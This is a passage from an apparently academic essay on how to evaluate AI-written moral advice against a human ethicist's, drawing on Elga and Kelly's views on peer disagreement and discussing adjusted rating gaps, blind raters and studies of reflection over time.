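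The real disagreement between the two is over how much it matters that many people agree. Elga accepts the reasoning behind Condorcet's theorem. If 99 people whose judgment you respect as much as your own have independently reached the same answer, your own view should count for very little. In the experiments, this reasoning supports leaving the match in, provided that raters are good judges who haven't all absorbed the same prejudice.

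Kelly imagines a student who has studied every argument about Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory that divides philosophers. He then imagines a world with exactly the same arguments where everyone happens to have been persuaded by the same side. He thinks it very doubtful that she should reach a different conclusion there. By this reasoning, once we have read Appiah's arguments, we learn little more about whether he is right from the share of raters who agree with him, though Kelly leaves open whether other people's opinions might count as some further evidence. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that moderate versions of the two positions converge, so the practical difference may be smaller than these examples suggest.

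Kelly also thinks dissenters are useful even when they have no new evidence, because people often don't take a case seriously until they meet someone who believes it. A reader might finish Appiah's reply still disagreeing with him but understanding her own position better, though if she is in a hurry, she may give the reply a 3.

Blind raters lack some information that both philosophers would want them to use. They don't know whether the writer is a philosopher with decades of experience or a program that answered in seconds, so they have to judge the writer's care from the text. Telling them who wrote the advice would solve that problem but create another, since raters in the main study by Meincke and colleagues chose GPT-4's advice less often when they knew its source.

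### Liking, reasoning and reflection

Whether to adjust for agreement depends on what we want to know. To learn which advice people like, we need the unadjusted gap. People like advice partly for its verdict, and someone choosing a columnist to please as many readers as possible has no reason to remove that effect. The answer holds only for people like the raters and for the verdicts the advisers gave.

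To judge which advice is better reasoned, given its verdict, we need the adjusted gap. Otherwise an AI could win by defending popular conclusions with mediocre arguments. Even the adjusted gap is an approximation, because it reflects the quality of the prose as well as the reasons. It would help to ask raters how well each reply supports its conclusion, instead of how useful it would be to them. Better reasoning also doesn't make a verdict right, since an adviser can argue well for a bad one.

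Neither gap shows which advice people would endorse after reflection. In the first section's example, the AI matches 70 of 100 raters and the ethicist 55, and the AI's lead is 0.18 points before adjustment and zero after it. Suppose we ask the same people again a month later. If nobody has changed their mind, the AI's verdicts still have 70 supporters and the ethicist's have 55. But if 25 of the 45 people the ethicist contradicted now agree with him, and only 5 of the 30 the AI contradicted now agree with it, the ethicist has 80 supporters and the AI 75. The ratings and prior verdicts from the first day are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

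This may be the most important of the three questions for anyone who wants an adviser to improve people's judgment. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, some scholars think AI moral advisers should help users challenge their assumptions and think for themselves, instead of acting as authorities. We can't tell whether advice has done that from a score given right after reading it.

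To find out, researchers would have to show the same raters both replies again after a few weeks, with the best objections to each, and ask what they now think. They would also need a comparison group that reflected on the letters for the same amount of time without any advice. Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons influenced people about as much as one with good reasons, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that anyone has reflected. After a few weeks, people may also have forgotten the arguments or settled on whichever answer requires the least of them.

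Asking people about their own dilemmas would be better still. A chatbot company could ask consenting users, a month after they received advice, whether they followed it and whether they still think it was right.
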